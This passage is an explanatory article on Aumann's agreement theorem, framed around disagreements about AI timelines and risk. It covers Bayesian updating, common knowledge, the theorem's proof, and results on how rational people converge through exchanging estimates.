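# Disagreement between rational experts: Aumann's agreement theorem and what it implies for disputes about AI timelines and risk

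## Priors, evidence and what counts as a disagreement

Aumann's agreement theorem gives conditions under which two rational people cannot knowingly hold different opinions. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people start with the same probabilities, revise them by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's probability for some event, then those two probabilities must be equal, even if the people have seen quite different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

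The theorem seems to conflict with experience, because informed people do keep disagreeing. Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, gives the examples of scientists who have exchanged views in person and in print for decades, and jurors at the end of a long trial. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have likewise argued for years about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

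Two pharmacologists might read the same trial reports on a new drug and disagree about whether it works. One puts the probability at 75% and the other at 60%, and each thinks the other is competent. Whether their disagreement means that at least one of them has made a mistake depends on what they based their estimates on besides the reports.

### Degrees of belief and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. For example, if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, the person's credences in them should sum to 1.

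One argument for this requirement uses betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone whose credence in a claim is 0.75 and whose credence in its denial is 0.30. If she bets in line with her credences, she will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. She has then spent $105 on two tickets that together pay exactly $100, so she loses $5 whether or not the claim is true. The argument has a known weakness, since a person who hates gambling may sensibly refuse to bet on something she firmly believes, but it illustrates what goes wrong when credences do not fit together.

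The prior is the set of probabilities a person holds before some evidence comes in, and the posterior is the probability they hold for a claim afterwards. The rule that leads from one to the other is conditionalization. In the encyclopedia's version it takes two steps. The person drops to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. The scaling leaves ratios alone: someone who thought one surviving possibility twice as probable as another still thinks so. Written as a formula for a hypothesis H and evidence E, this is Bayes' rule:

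P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The rule is easier to use in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a claim correspond to a probability of 75%. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The term "likelihood" can be misleading because, as Easwaran (2011) notes in *Bayesianism II*, P(E | H) is standardly called the "likelihood" of the hypothesis, although it is a probability of the evidence.

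*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang 2022) gives an example that fits the two pharmacologists. A good drug cures a patient with probability 3/4, and a bad one with probability 1/4. If the trial reports cover only one patient, who recovers, the likelihood ratio is 3/4 divided by 1/4, or 3. A reader who began 50% confident that the drug is good, or at odds of 1 to 1, moves to 3 to 1, or 75%. A more sceptical reader who began at 20%, or 1 to 4, moves to 3 to 4, or about 43%.

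If the patient had not recovered, the ratio would have been 1/3 and the first reader would have dropped from 50% to 25%. Before the result came in, she thought recovery and failure equally probable, and the average of 75% and 25% is the 50% she started from. Whenever a person updates by conditionalizing, her prior equals the average of her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is. So if she expects the next trial to raise her confidence on average, she should already have raised it.

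### What a prior contains

The only evidence from the patient was the recovery. The figures of 3/4 and 1/4 came from what the reader already believed about good and bad drugs, so they are as much a part of the prior as the opening 50%.

Suppose the second pharmacologist also begins at 50% but knows the disease as one that often clears up by itself. She thinks that half of all patients recover on a useless drug. Each of the two then has a prior over four possible states of the world:

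| State of the world | First pharmacologist | Second pharmacologist |
|---|---|---|
| Drug good, patient recovers | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Drug good, patient does not recover | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Drug bad, patient recovers | 1/8 | 2/8 |
| Drug bad, patient does not recover | 3/8 | 2/8 |

Both columns give "drug good" a total of one half. When the patient recovers, both pharmacologists strike out the second and fourth rows and rescale the rest. The first now has 3/8 for "drug good" against 1/8, which gives a probability of 75%. The second has 3/8 against 2/8, which gives 60%. They started with the same probability that the drug works, saw the same patient and did the arithmetic correctly, yet they now disagree. If someone had asked them beforehand only for that probability, they would have seemed to share a prior.

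Real priors cover much more than four rows. Dai, in *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement*, describes a prior as a set of weights on whole possible world-histories. Aumann needs a prior this comprehensive because his full description of a state includes how information reaches each person. The pharmacologists' priors therefore include beliefs about which trials the manufacturer would have published and how honestly the investigators report side effects. A reader who thinks that companies hide their failed trials expects to see favourable reports whether or not the drug is any good, so a favourable report has a likelihood ratio close to 1 for her and barely changes her mind.

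Differences of this kind can even lead people to update in opposite directions on the same evidence. *Priors as Mathematical Objects* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of an urn of ten red and white balls, drawn without replacement. One observer is sure that the urn holds five of each colour. A second thinks that an unknown proportion governs the mix and treats every proportion as equally probable. A third treats every sequence of colours as equally probable. All three give 50% to red on the first draw. If that ball is red, the first observer's probability of red on the next draw falls to 4/9, because four of the nine remaining balls are red, while the second's rises to 2/3 and the third's stays at 1/2. Yudkowsky concludes that the prior is the whole distribution over sequences of draws, including how each observer will learn from them, rather than the initial 0.5.

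Neth shows that the third observer's seemingly neutral starting point prevents learning from evidence. Someone who treats all sequences of green and blue emeralds as equally probable, and then sees 99 of 100 emeralds, all of them green, still gives the last one an even chance of being green. Someone who instead treats every *number* of green emeralds as equally probable could also claim to start from complete ignorance, but would give the last one a 100/101 chance of being green.

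Evidence leaves less room for this when a hypothesis entails it. P(E | H) is then 1, so nobody who conditionalizes can become less confident in the hypothesis on seeing the evidence. For example, Einstein's general theory of relativity entails that a massive body deflects light, and astronomers observed the deflection during the solar eclipse of 1919. How much an observation like this raises people's confidence still depends on how surprising they found it, and so on their priors. For most of the evidence that experts argue over, a hypothesis makes the evidence more or less probable without entailing it. In those cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conditionalization alone does not determine even whether confidence should rise or fall.

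### The same evidence, and different evidence

Two people have a common prior when they update from one and the same full assignment of probabilities, every row of the table included. If they also have identical evidence, agreement follows by arithmetic. Lederman writes the shared prior as μ. For any claim H and total evidence E, the posterior is then

μ(H | E) = μ(H and E) / μ(E)

and nothing in that fraction refers to the person doing the sum. Two people who put the same μ and the same E into it can no more get different answers than two people adding up the same column of figures.

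So when two people give different probabilities for the same event, their priors differ, their evidence differs, or at least one of them has failed to conditionalize correctly. Only the last is a mistake in reasoning, though whether a prior can itself be irrational is contested. The pharmacologists in the table differ in their priors. In practice their evidence would almost certainly differ too, even if they had read the same trial reports, because E stands for everything a person has learned and the reports are a small part of it. One of them may have watched an earlier drug of the same family fail, or have worked with the investigators and come to distrust them.

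Aumann's theorem is surprising because it does not require people with a common prior to share all their evidence to reach agreement. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by treating every bias as equally probable, and each makes one private toss. The one who sees heads raises her probability of heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3, while the one who sees tails lowers his to 1/3. They then tell each other only those two fractions. He can work out from the 2/3 that she saw heads, and she can work out from the 1/3 that he saw tails. Each now knows that the tosses gave one head and one tail, so both return to 1/2.

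The probabilities alone were enough, even though neither person described a toss. Economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), say that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. With the coin the summary is perfect, because each person knows the other's prior and knows that there was exactly one toss. An estimate of "60%" from a pharmacologist with twenty years of practice is much harder to interpret. Very different bodies of evidence could have led her to it, and a colleague who does not know her prior cannot tell whether the number reflects something she has seen or something she assumed from the start.

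### Disagreements that are not about the facts

The theorem is about the probabilities people assign to a single event, meaning a definite set of states of the world. Any gap between two people's probabilities counts as a disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) calls this usage slightly artificial, since people at 75% and 60% would both say that a drug probably works. It also sets aside matters of taste, where there may be no fact to assign a probability to. Many expert disputes that look factual fall outside the theorem for other reasons.

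People may be using a word differently. If one pharmacologist means by "works" that the drug lowers blood pressure, and the other means that it prevents heart attacks, then 75% and 60% are probabilities of two different events, and each might accept the other's number once she knew which event it described. Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, calls such a dispute merely verbal when nothing important to the subject depends on how people use the word, and he regards merely verbal disputes as obstacles to reaching the substantive issues. A practical test is for the two to restate their claims without "works". If they still give different probabilities for a fall in heart attacks over five years, they have a factual disagreement. The word itself can matter, as when a regulator may license only drugs that "work". People then have good reason to argue about what should count as working, but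 trial data alone will not settle that argument.

A difference in values can also look like a difference in belief. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes disagreement over what to believe from disagreement over what to do, using the example of a doctor choosing between surgery and continued medication. She and her colleagues agree that it is a close call. She can suspend judgment about which is better, but she still has to choose a treatment, because putting off the operation is itself a choice. A dispute over action can be recast as a dispute over whether "we should operate" is true, but that claim still depends on values, such as how heavily to weigh months of discomfort against a small risk of death. Two doctors who assign the same probability to every medical outcome could therefore disagree about it.

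Bonanno (2015) gives an example from a television game show in which the best choice doesn't depend on probabilities. Sarah and Steven each secretly choose to split or steal a prize of $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she does at least as well by stealing, whatever Steven does. If she likes a fair division best, and would rather Steven got the money than nobody, she does better by splitting, whatever he does. These two versions of Sarah would choose differently whatever they believed about Steven's honesty, so their choices don't imply that they disagree about him.

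Experts may also use every word in the same sense and still be answering different questions. For example, a person can consistently give a drug a 20% chance of approval within two years and a 60% chance within ten, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Conditions matter as much as dates, since the chance of approval if funding continues can differ from the overall chance.

The hardest case to notice is when two people condition in opposite directions. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain disease, and that a test comes back positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. One doctor says "95%", meaning the probability of a positive result for a patient with the disease. Another says "16%", meaning the probability of the disease for a patient with a positive result. The second figure comes from multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 99 by the likelihood ratio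 of 19 (95% divided by 5%), which gives odds of 19 to 99, or about 16%. Both figures are correct, so the doctors do not disagree. But if the first doctor tells a patient who tested positive that she is 95% likely to have the disease, the two do disagree about a fact, and anyone who accepts the figures should conclude that he is wrong. He has ignored how rare the disease is, an error known as base-rate neglect.

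## Aumann's theorem and its proof

Aaronson (2015) says in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* that the theorem sounds like a mistake at first but seems trivial once people see the three-line proof. The proof is short because most of the difficulty is in the definitions, which represent what people know as sets of possible states of the world.

### Information partitions

The model has a finite set of possible states, exactly one of which is the true state. A person's information divides these states into groups called cells, with each state in exactly one cell. This division is her information partition. She knows which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within that cell apart.

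Bonanno gives the example of a doctor who has narrowed the cause of a patient's symptoms to five possibilities: a bacterial infection, a viral infection, a drug allergy, a food allergy, or something in the environment. A positive lab test would rule out the last three, and a negative one would rule out the two infections. Once she has the result, her partition has two cells, one with the two infections and the other with the remaining three causes.

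An event is the set of states in which some claim is true. A person knows an event if her whole cell lies inside it, because the claim then holds in every state she still considers possible. If the patient has a viral infection, the doctor knows that the cause is "an infection or the environment", because that is true in both states in her cell. If the cause is environmental, the claim is still true, but she does not know it, because she cannot rule out an allergy.

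Under this definition, nobody can know something false, because the true state always lies in the person's own cell. The definition also implies that whenever people do not know something, they know that they do not know it.

A person's cell is her total evidence, so if her prior is μ and her cell is D, her posterior for an event A is μ(A | D).

### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

Mutual knowledge of a fact requires only that everyone in the group knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at a class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she is the only one who knows. If one of them then announces to the class that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

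The extra levels can make a practical difference, as another of Bonanno's examples shows. A professor puts a red or white hat on each of three students, here called Dana, Erik and Fay. Each can see the other two hats but not their own. All three hats are red, so each student sees two red hats and knows the hats are not all white. Each also knows that the other two know this. Dana, for instance, can see that Fay's hat is red, and she knows that Erik can see it too.

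But Dana does not know that Erik knows that Fay knows it. Dana's own hat might be white. If it were, Erik would see a white hat on Dana and think that his own might be white too. If both were white, Fay would see two white hats and could not rule out that her own was white too.

The professor announces that the hats are not all white and asks Dana, Erik and Fay in turn whether they know the colour of their own hats. Dana says no, so the others learn that she does not see two white hats. If Fay's hat were white, Erik could then work out that his was red. He also says no, so Fay concludes that her hat is red. Without the announcement, nobody would have worked out their own hat's colour, however many times the professor asked, even though all three already knew that the hats were not all white.

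To write the levels down, let K₁(E) be the set of states in which person 1 knows the event E. This set is itself an event, so person 2 can know it or fail to know it. For two people, the levels of mutual knowledge are:

M₁(E) = the states in which both people know E

M₂(E) = the states in which both people know M₁(E)

M₃(E) = the states in which both people know M₂(E)

The list continues in the same way, and E is common knowledge in the states that belong to every set on it.

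The idea of common knowledge is older than Aumann's paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis in his book *Convention*, also from 1969, where he used common knowledge to explain how people coordinate their behaviour. Because finite minds cannot hold infinitely many thoughts about each other's thoughts, Lewis based his account on what people have reason to believe, whether or not they have thought it through. He later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, since "there is no assurance that it will be knowledge".

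### Replacing the endless list with one check

Aumann's definition of common knowledge needs only a single check, so nobody has to verify infinitely many levels of knowledge one at a time. He often gets credit for the first such finite method, although Friedell's work came earlier.

An event is common knowledge between two people, Alice and Bob, if it holds in every state of a set built up from the true state. The set starts with the true state and every state that Alice cannot tell apart from it. Bob's step then adds every state that he could not tell apart from some state already in the set. Alice's step does the same for her, and the two steps alternate until there is nothing left to add. Aaronson calls this "zigzagging" between the two partitions.

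This definition agrees with the endless list. Suppose E is false in some state that the zigzag reaches in three steps, through Alice, then Bob, then Alice. Then Alice considers it possible that Bob considers it possible that Alice considers it possible that E is false. So it is not true that Alice knows that Bob knows that Alice knows E, and the list fails at the third level. If E holds throughout the set, the zigzag never reaches a state where E is false, so every level of the list holds.

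Repeating the procedure from every starting state produces a new partition of the states, called the finest common coarsening, or meet, of the two original partitions. It is a common coarsening because each of its cells consists of whole cells of Alice's partition and also of whole cells of Bob's. It is the finest because splitting any of its cells further would cut through one of Alice's or Bob's cells.

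A game from Bonanno illustrates the procedure. A host secretly picks 2, 4 or 6. She writes the number just below it on one slip and the number just above it on another, shuffles the slips, and gives one to Alice and one to Bob, who are in separate rooms. Each writes down a pair of numbers. If the two pairs match and include the number on Bob's slip, each player wins $1,000. Otherwise each pays the host $1,000. Alice and Bob may agree on a plan beforehand.

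They might plan to write "1 and 3" if Bob has 1 or 3, and "5 and 7" if he has 5 or 7. This plan fails if Alice has 3, because she cannot tell whether Bob has 1 or 5. They can find a better plan by following the zigzag. Suppose Bob has 1 and Alice has 3. Alice cannot rule out that Bob has 5. If he had 5, he could not rule out that Alice had 7. If she had 7, she would know that he had 5, so the zigzag stops after reaching three of the six possible deals.

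| Host's number | Bob's slip | Alice's slip | Common knowledge about Bob's slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | It is 1 or 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | It is 1 or 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | It is 1 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | It is 3 or 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | It is 3 or 7 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | It is 3 or 7 |

If they write "1 and 5" in the first three cases and "3 and 7" in the others, they always win. Bob's information divides the first three rows into two cells, one containing the first row and the other containing the second and third. Alice's information divides the same rows into one cell containing the first and second and another containing the third. The proof uses the fact that both people's cells fill the same set exactly.

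### The theorem and the three steps of its proof

Let μ be a prior that gives positive probability to every state in a finite set. Alice and Bob both start from μ, and each conditionalizes on the cell of their own partition that contains the true state. Aumann's theorem is that, for any event A, if it is common knowledge in the true state that Alice's posterior for A is p and Bob's is q, then p = q.

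The proof starts with the set C of all states that the zigzag reaches from the true state. C consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, because if it held only part of a cell, another step through Alice's partition would bring in the rest. These cells, D₁, D₂, …, Dₖ, do not overlap, and together they make up C.

Next, consider what Alice's posterior would be in each of these cells. Since it is common knowledge that her posterior is p, it must be p in every state in C, including states that she herself can rule out. So for each cell Dⱼ, μ(A | Dⱼ) = p, which is the same as

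μ(A and Dⱼ) = p × μ(Dⱼ)

Finally, add up these equations for all of Alice's cells in C. The left-hand sides sum to μ(A and C), and the right-hand sides sum to p × μ(C). Dividing by μ(C) gives

p = μ(A and C) / μ(C) = μ(A | C)

C is also a union of Bob's cells, so the same steps give q = μ(A | C). This value depends only on the prior μ, the event A and the set C, which are the same for both people, so p = q.

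Alice's cells are like the wards of a hospital, and Bob's are like the age groups of its patients. If 30% of the patients in every ward recover, then 30% of the hospital's patients recover, whatever the sizes of the wards. The recovery rate can't also be 40% in every age group, because the overall rate would then be 40%.

The proof uses all three premises. Conditionalization makes Alice's posterior equal to μ(A | Dⱼ). Common knowledge makes that posterior the same in every cell of C. The common prior ensures that Alice's and Bob's sums use the same μ. If Bob started from a different prior ν, his sum would give ν(A | C), which need not equal μ(A | C).

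The same proof works for any finite number of people, as Leifer and Duarte (2022) show in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. They also extend the argument to quantum theory, where some earlier work had suggested that people could agree to disagree. They attribute the result to the structure of common knowledge and the way people condition on what they learn. Aaronson states the proof for expected values rather than probabilities, so it also covers two people's estimates of a quantity, such as next year's rainfall.

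The theorem requires both opinions to be common knowledge, not just one. In Aaronson's example, a stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex, and Bob learns whether the stranger is old or young. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice gives "woman" a probability of 100% and Bob gives it 50%. The zigzag reaches all four possibilities. Bob's posterior would be 50% in any of them, so it is common knowledge, and it equals the probability of "woman" over the whole set, as the proof requires. Alice's posterior would have been 0% if the stranger had been a man. Bob cannot rule that out, so he does not know her posterior, and it is not common knowledge.

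### A disagreement that both people know about

Aumann constructed an example in which Alice and Bob know each other's posteriors and still disagree. The state is the roll of a fair four-sided die, numbered 1 to 4. Alice learns only whether the roll is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. Event A is a roll of 1 or 4.

| Roll | Is A true? | Rolls Alice considers possible | Alice's posterior for A | Rolls Bob considers possible | Bob's posterior for A |
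|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | No | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

Suppose the roll is 1. Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Bob knows Alice's posterior because it would be 1/2 whatever the roll. Alice knows Bob's because she considers only 1 and 2 possible, and his posterior is 1/3 in both cases. So both posteriors are mutual knowledge, and each person knows that they disagree.

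The chain breaks at the second level because Alice knows Bob's posterior, but Bob does not know that she does. He thinks the roll might be 3. If it were, Alice would know only that it was 3 or 4, and she could not rule out that Bob had seen a 4 and was certain of A.

The zigzag gives the same result. Bob cannot tell state 1 from state 3, and Alice cannot tell state 3 from state 4, so the zigzag reaches all four states. "Bob's posterior is 1/3" is false in state 4 and therefore cannot be common knowledge. Alice's posterior is 1/2 in every state, which equals the prior probability of A. If Bob's posterior were also common knowledge, it would have to be 1/2 too. Announcing their posteriors to each other would change which states they could rule out, and so could make both posteriors common knowledge.

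Disagreement can also survive several more levels of mutual knowledge. Suppose that a number from 1 to 9 is drawn at random, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is 1, 5 or 9. Alice learns whether the number falls in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9, and Bob learns whether it falls in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Alice's posterior is always 1/3, while Bob's is 1 if the number is 9 and 1/4 otherwise. If the number is 1, both know the two posteriors, both know that both know them, and both know that too. The fourth level fails because Bob cannot rule out 4. If the number were 4, Alice could not rule out 5; if it were 5, Bob could not rule out 8; and if it were 8, Alice could not rule out 9, where Bob's posterior would be different.

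### What does not follow from the theorem

People whose posteriors are common knowledge need not have pooled their evidence. In the earlier example, Alice knows a stranger's sex and Bob knows the stranger's age. If the event is changed to "an old man or a young woman", Alice gives it a probability of 1/2 whether she learns that the stranger is a man or a woman, and Bob gives it 1/2 whether he learns "old" or "young". Their posteriors are common knowledge and equal, as the theorem requires. Yet if they told each other what they had learned, they would know for certain whether the event was true. Their shared posterior is the probability of A given C, and C can leave out much of what the two people know between them.

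The opinion they share can also be far from the truth. Bonanno describes two scientists with a common prior who each run a different experiment. Both initially give a certain proposition a probability of 75%. After exchanging their revised estimates twice, they have common knowledge that both now put it at 7/9, or about 78%. The proposition is false, but neither scientist has made a mistake. By that point their estimates reflect everything the two experiments can reveal together. The results leave two states possible, and the one in which the proposition is true had the higher prior probability.

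People can know that they disagree and still be rational. In the die example, Alice and Bob share a prior, update correctly and know exactly how far apart their posteriors are, but they can still disagree because Bob's posterior is not common knowledge. When two people disagree in practice, at least one of the theorem's conditions does not hold, but the theorem can't be used to tell which one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who lack common knowledge that they all update by conditionalization can also explain a difference of opinion by supposing that someone else has updated wrongly. But the encyclopedia questions whether a lack of common knowledge can explain disagreement in general, because in some cases denying that people have the required common knowledge looks like an ad hoc way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The alternative is to deny that they started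 from a common prior.

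## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Aumann's theorem assumes that people's posteriors are already common knowledge, but doesn't explain how they become so. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process in which two people with a common prior take turns announcing their current posteriors for an event. After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number, and conditionalizes on the states that remain. If the number of states is finite, the two reach agreement after finitely many announcements.

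### How repeating a number can convey information

The four-sided die from the previous section illustrates the process. Alice knows only whether the roll is low or high, Bob knows only whether it is a 4, and event A is a roll of 1 or 4. The roll is 1, so Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3.

Alice speaks first and says 1/2. Bob learns nothing from this, because she would have said 1/2 whatever the roll. He says 1/3, which rules out a 4. Alice had already ruled out a 4, so she says 1/2 again.

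Her number has not changed, but this time Bob learns something. If the roll had been 3, Alice would have started out thinking it was 3 or 4. When Bob said 1/3, she would have ruled out 4 and lowered her probability to 0. Since she didn't, the roll must be 1 or 2, and Bob raises his probability to 1/2.

| Roll | Alice's first announcement | Bob's first | Alice's second | Bob's second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
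| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The process must end because the announcements can rule out only finitely many states for an onlooker who shares the prior and hears nothing else. Once two announcements in a row rule nothing out, Alice's posterior is the same across all remaining states, and so is Bob's. Both posteriors are then common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal. Liang shows that this takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two partitions. Alice and Bob have two cells each, so they need fewer than four steps, and Alice's second announcement was enough.

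The fair die is a special case, because Alice's two cells happen to give the same posterior. Suppose instead that the die is loaded, so that a 1 has probability 26%, a 2 has 24%, and a 3 and a 4 have 25% each. Alice's posterior is now 52% after a low roll and 50% after a high one. As soon as she says "52%", Bob knows that the roll is low and moves to 52% himself. *We Can't Disagree Forever* shows more generally that, with probability 1, a single step takes the two people to the opinion they would have held after sharing all their information.

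Agreement that fast depends on Alice and Bob announcing exact numbers. If Alice rounds to the nearest ten per cent, Bob again learns nothing from her first announcement. According to *Disagreement is unpredictable*, by the economist Hanson (2002), some kinds of announcement typically produce agreement in one step but may have to carry an enormous amount of information, while others need only a few bits each but may require an enormous number of announcements. If people also acquire new private information between announcements, they may never converge.

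### Conversations that look irrational

Rational people who exchange opinions can reach agreement suddenly rather than gradually. For any number of exchanges, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found a case in which two people hold to different opinions for that many exchanges and then agree. In an unpublished 2016 paper, Polemarchakis showed more generally that any dialogue could be rational. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives a new proof of a similar result, that almost any finite sequence of opinions could come from two people who share a prior and update correctly. The one exception is that if somebody states a probability of 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. A speaker could therefore be 99.9999% sure of something and then, at her next turn, 99.9999% sure of the opposite.

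Their proof builds the situation backwards from the end of the conversation. For example, to make Bob say 1/4 before both settle on 3/4, it starts with two states that neither person can tell apart, one with weight 3/4 in which A is true and one with weight 1/4 in which A is false. With only these states, both would say 3/4. The proof then adds a third state, with weight 2, in which A is false. Alice can tell it apart from the others, but Bob can't. Bob's posterior is now 3/4 divided by the total weight of 3, which is 1/4. After he announces it, Alice says 3/4. She would have said 0 in the third state, so Bob rules out that state and also says 3/4.

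Adding more states, which Alice and Bob in turn cannot distinguish from the earlier ones, adds opinions to the start of the conversation. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use this method to construct a dialogue in which the two people agree on 1/4 for four announcements and then both change to 3/4.

A list of the numbers that two people exchanged is therefore very weak evidence that either was irrational. But the proof relies on a prior and partitions chosen to fit the list. Someone who knows roughly what information the two people had could still find that no plausible prior would have led them to those numbers.

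### Why nobody can publicly foresee the next disagreement

A Bayesian cannot expect her own opinion to move in a particular direction, because her current probability is already the average of the probabilities she might hold next. Hanson extended this rule to other people's opinions.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson gives the example of Alice and Bob estimating the chance that anyone will have built useful quantum computers by 2050. Bob says 5%, and Alice replies 90%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to average 90%, not just rise to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgment. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows.

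Bob should do all the moving at this point because he spoke first. Alice had heard his 5% before she said 90%, so she had already taken into account whatever she could learn from it, but Bob has not yet done the same with her 90%. If he now says 70%, we should expect her to move to 70%.

The arithmetic is the same as in the proof of Aumann's theorem. Once Bob has heard Alice say 90%, his cells divide up the set of states in which she would have said that. His posteriors in those cells, weighted by each cell's probability, must therefore average 90% too.

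This average covers every state in which Alice would have said 90%, and she may know more about which state she is in. With the fair die, for example, Alice says 1/2 after a roll of 1 and knows that Bob will reply 1/3. After a high roll she would also say 1/2, but would expect his reply to average 2/3, since he would say 1/3 after a 3 and 1 after a 4. An onlooker who had heard only her 1/2 would expect Bob's reply to average 1/2. Aaronson's version of the rule is about Alice's own expectation, so it is sure to hold only when everything she knows that bears on Bob's reply can be inferred from her number.

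Hanson's theorem avoids this problem because it concerns what people can publicly foresee. Let X be Alice's current estimate and Z her expectation of Bob's later estimate. If it is common knowledge between them that Z is at least as high as X, then Z equals X, and the same holds if it is common knowledge that Z is no higher. This follows because X and Z have the same average over the set of states consistent with their common knowledge, so Z − X averages zero over that set. If Z − X is never negative there, it must be zero in every state.

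For example, suppose Alice promises to tell Bob, before he replies, whether she expects his estimate to be above or below hers. After a low roll she would want to say "below". But Bob would then know that the roll is 1 or 2 and would say 1/2, so the disagreement she predicted would disappear. Hanson's result holds at any point in a conversation, even if both people are acquiring new private information as they talk.

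When two Bayesians exchange estimates, the best forecast of the next estimate, for an onlooker who shares their prior, is the last one, whichever of them gave it. In most human arguments, a better forecast is that each person will stay close to their own previous estimate. Aaronson remarks that opponents in real life don't usually enter an argument expecting to convince or be convinced. If Bob moves from 5% to 10% and then to 15%, those numbers alone don't prove him irrational, since *Rational Dialogues* shows that almost any sequence is possible. But if Alice, Bob and everyone listening could predict his next small concession, he should already have made it. Hanson thinks this makes his result easier to test than Aumann's, though still "far from easy".

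### How many messages agreement takes

A process that ends after finitely many steps could still outlast a human lifetime. Aaronson at first suspected that honest, rational people would agree if they told each other everything they knew, and that they disagree because they don't have time to do so. His results led him to conclude that lack of time doesn't explain their disagreement.

He asks for approximate agreement, which he defines with two numbers. The two people's estimates should lie within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where the common prior supplies the probability. Aaronson proves that if the two take turns announcing their current estimates, they reach this point after at most

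1/(δε²)

messages. To agree within 10 percentage points with a probability of 90%, ε and δ are both 0.1, and the limit is 1,000 messages. To agree within 25 points with a probability of 75%, it is 64. Aaronson considers even that loose standard impressive. If any two people could meet it after an hour's conversation about whether unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100, he writes, the world would be a remarkably different place.

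The limit on the number of messages does not depend on how much either person knows, so it is the same for two people with a lifetime's expertise as for two who have each seen a single coin toss.

The count is bounded because each substantial disagreement uses up part of a limited supply. For every state, take the square of the estimate that the person would announce, then average these squares using the prior. In the die example, the average is 1/4 for Alice's first announcement, 1/3 for Bob's first and 3/8 for Alice's second, where it stays. It can never fall. When one person responds to the other's announcement, the average square rises by exactly the average squared gap between the two estimates:

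average of (new estimate)² − average of (old estimate)² = average of (new estimate − old estimate)²

Alice's first announcement and Bob's reply differ by 1/6 for three of the four rolls and by 1/2 for the other. The average squared difference is 1/12, or 1/3 − 1/4.

Until the two people approximately agree, their estimates differ by more than ε with a probability of at least δ, so the average squared gap is more than δε². Each message therefore adds more than δε² to a quantity that began at 0 or above and cannot exceed 1, which means they can exchange at most 1/(δε²) messages before they approximately agree. Aaronson compares the estimates to a random walk between barriers at 0 and 1, which can be expected to reach a barrier after about 1/ε² steps of size ε.

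Aaronson's result does not depend on speakers conveying a vast amount of information in the decimal places of a few exact numbers. He also proves a limit for a version in which each speaker says only "high", "medium" or "low", compared with the estimate of an onlooker who has heard the conversation so far. The limit on the number of messages still grows in proportion to 1/(δε²), but it is 3,072 times larger, or about 3 million messages when ε and δ are 0.1. Aaronson did not try to reduce the multiplier.

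Some conversations do take nearly the maximum number of messages. In one of Aaronson's examples, Alice and Bob hold a series of facts that matter only in combination. Alice's first message reveals a fact that resolves their disagreement, but it also makes one of Bob's facts relevant, which creates a new disagreement of the same size. Bob's reply resolves that disagreement and creates another in the same way. Announcing estimates is inefficient here, because the two could agree after one short message each if they sent their facts with deliberate random errors, adding more errors to each successive fact.

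Larger groups can also reach agreement, even when people talk only to their neighbours. If N people can all reach each other through chains of at most d links, a number of messages proportional to Nd²/(δε²) is enough.

These limits apply only to approximate agreement. To agree exactly, two people may have to tell each other everything they know. The probability of success also comes from their own prior, so Aaronson has shown that both can enter the conversation expecting to agree. If the true state is one they both considered extremely unlikely, the conversation could last much longer.

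### Reasoners with limited computing power

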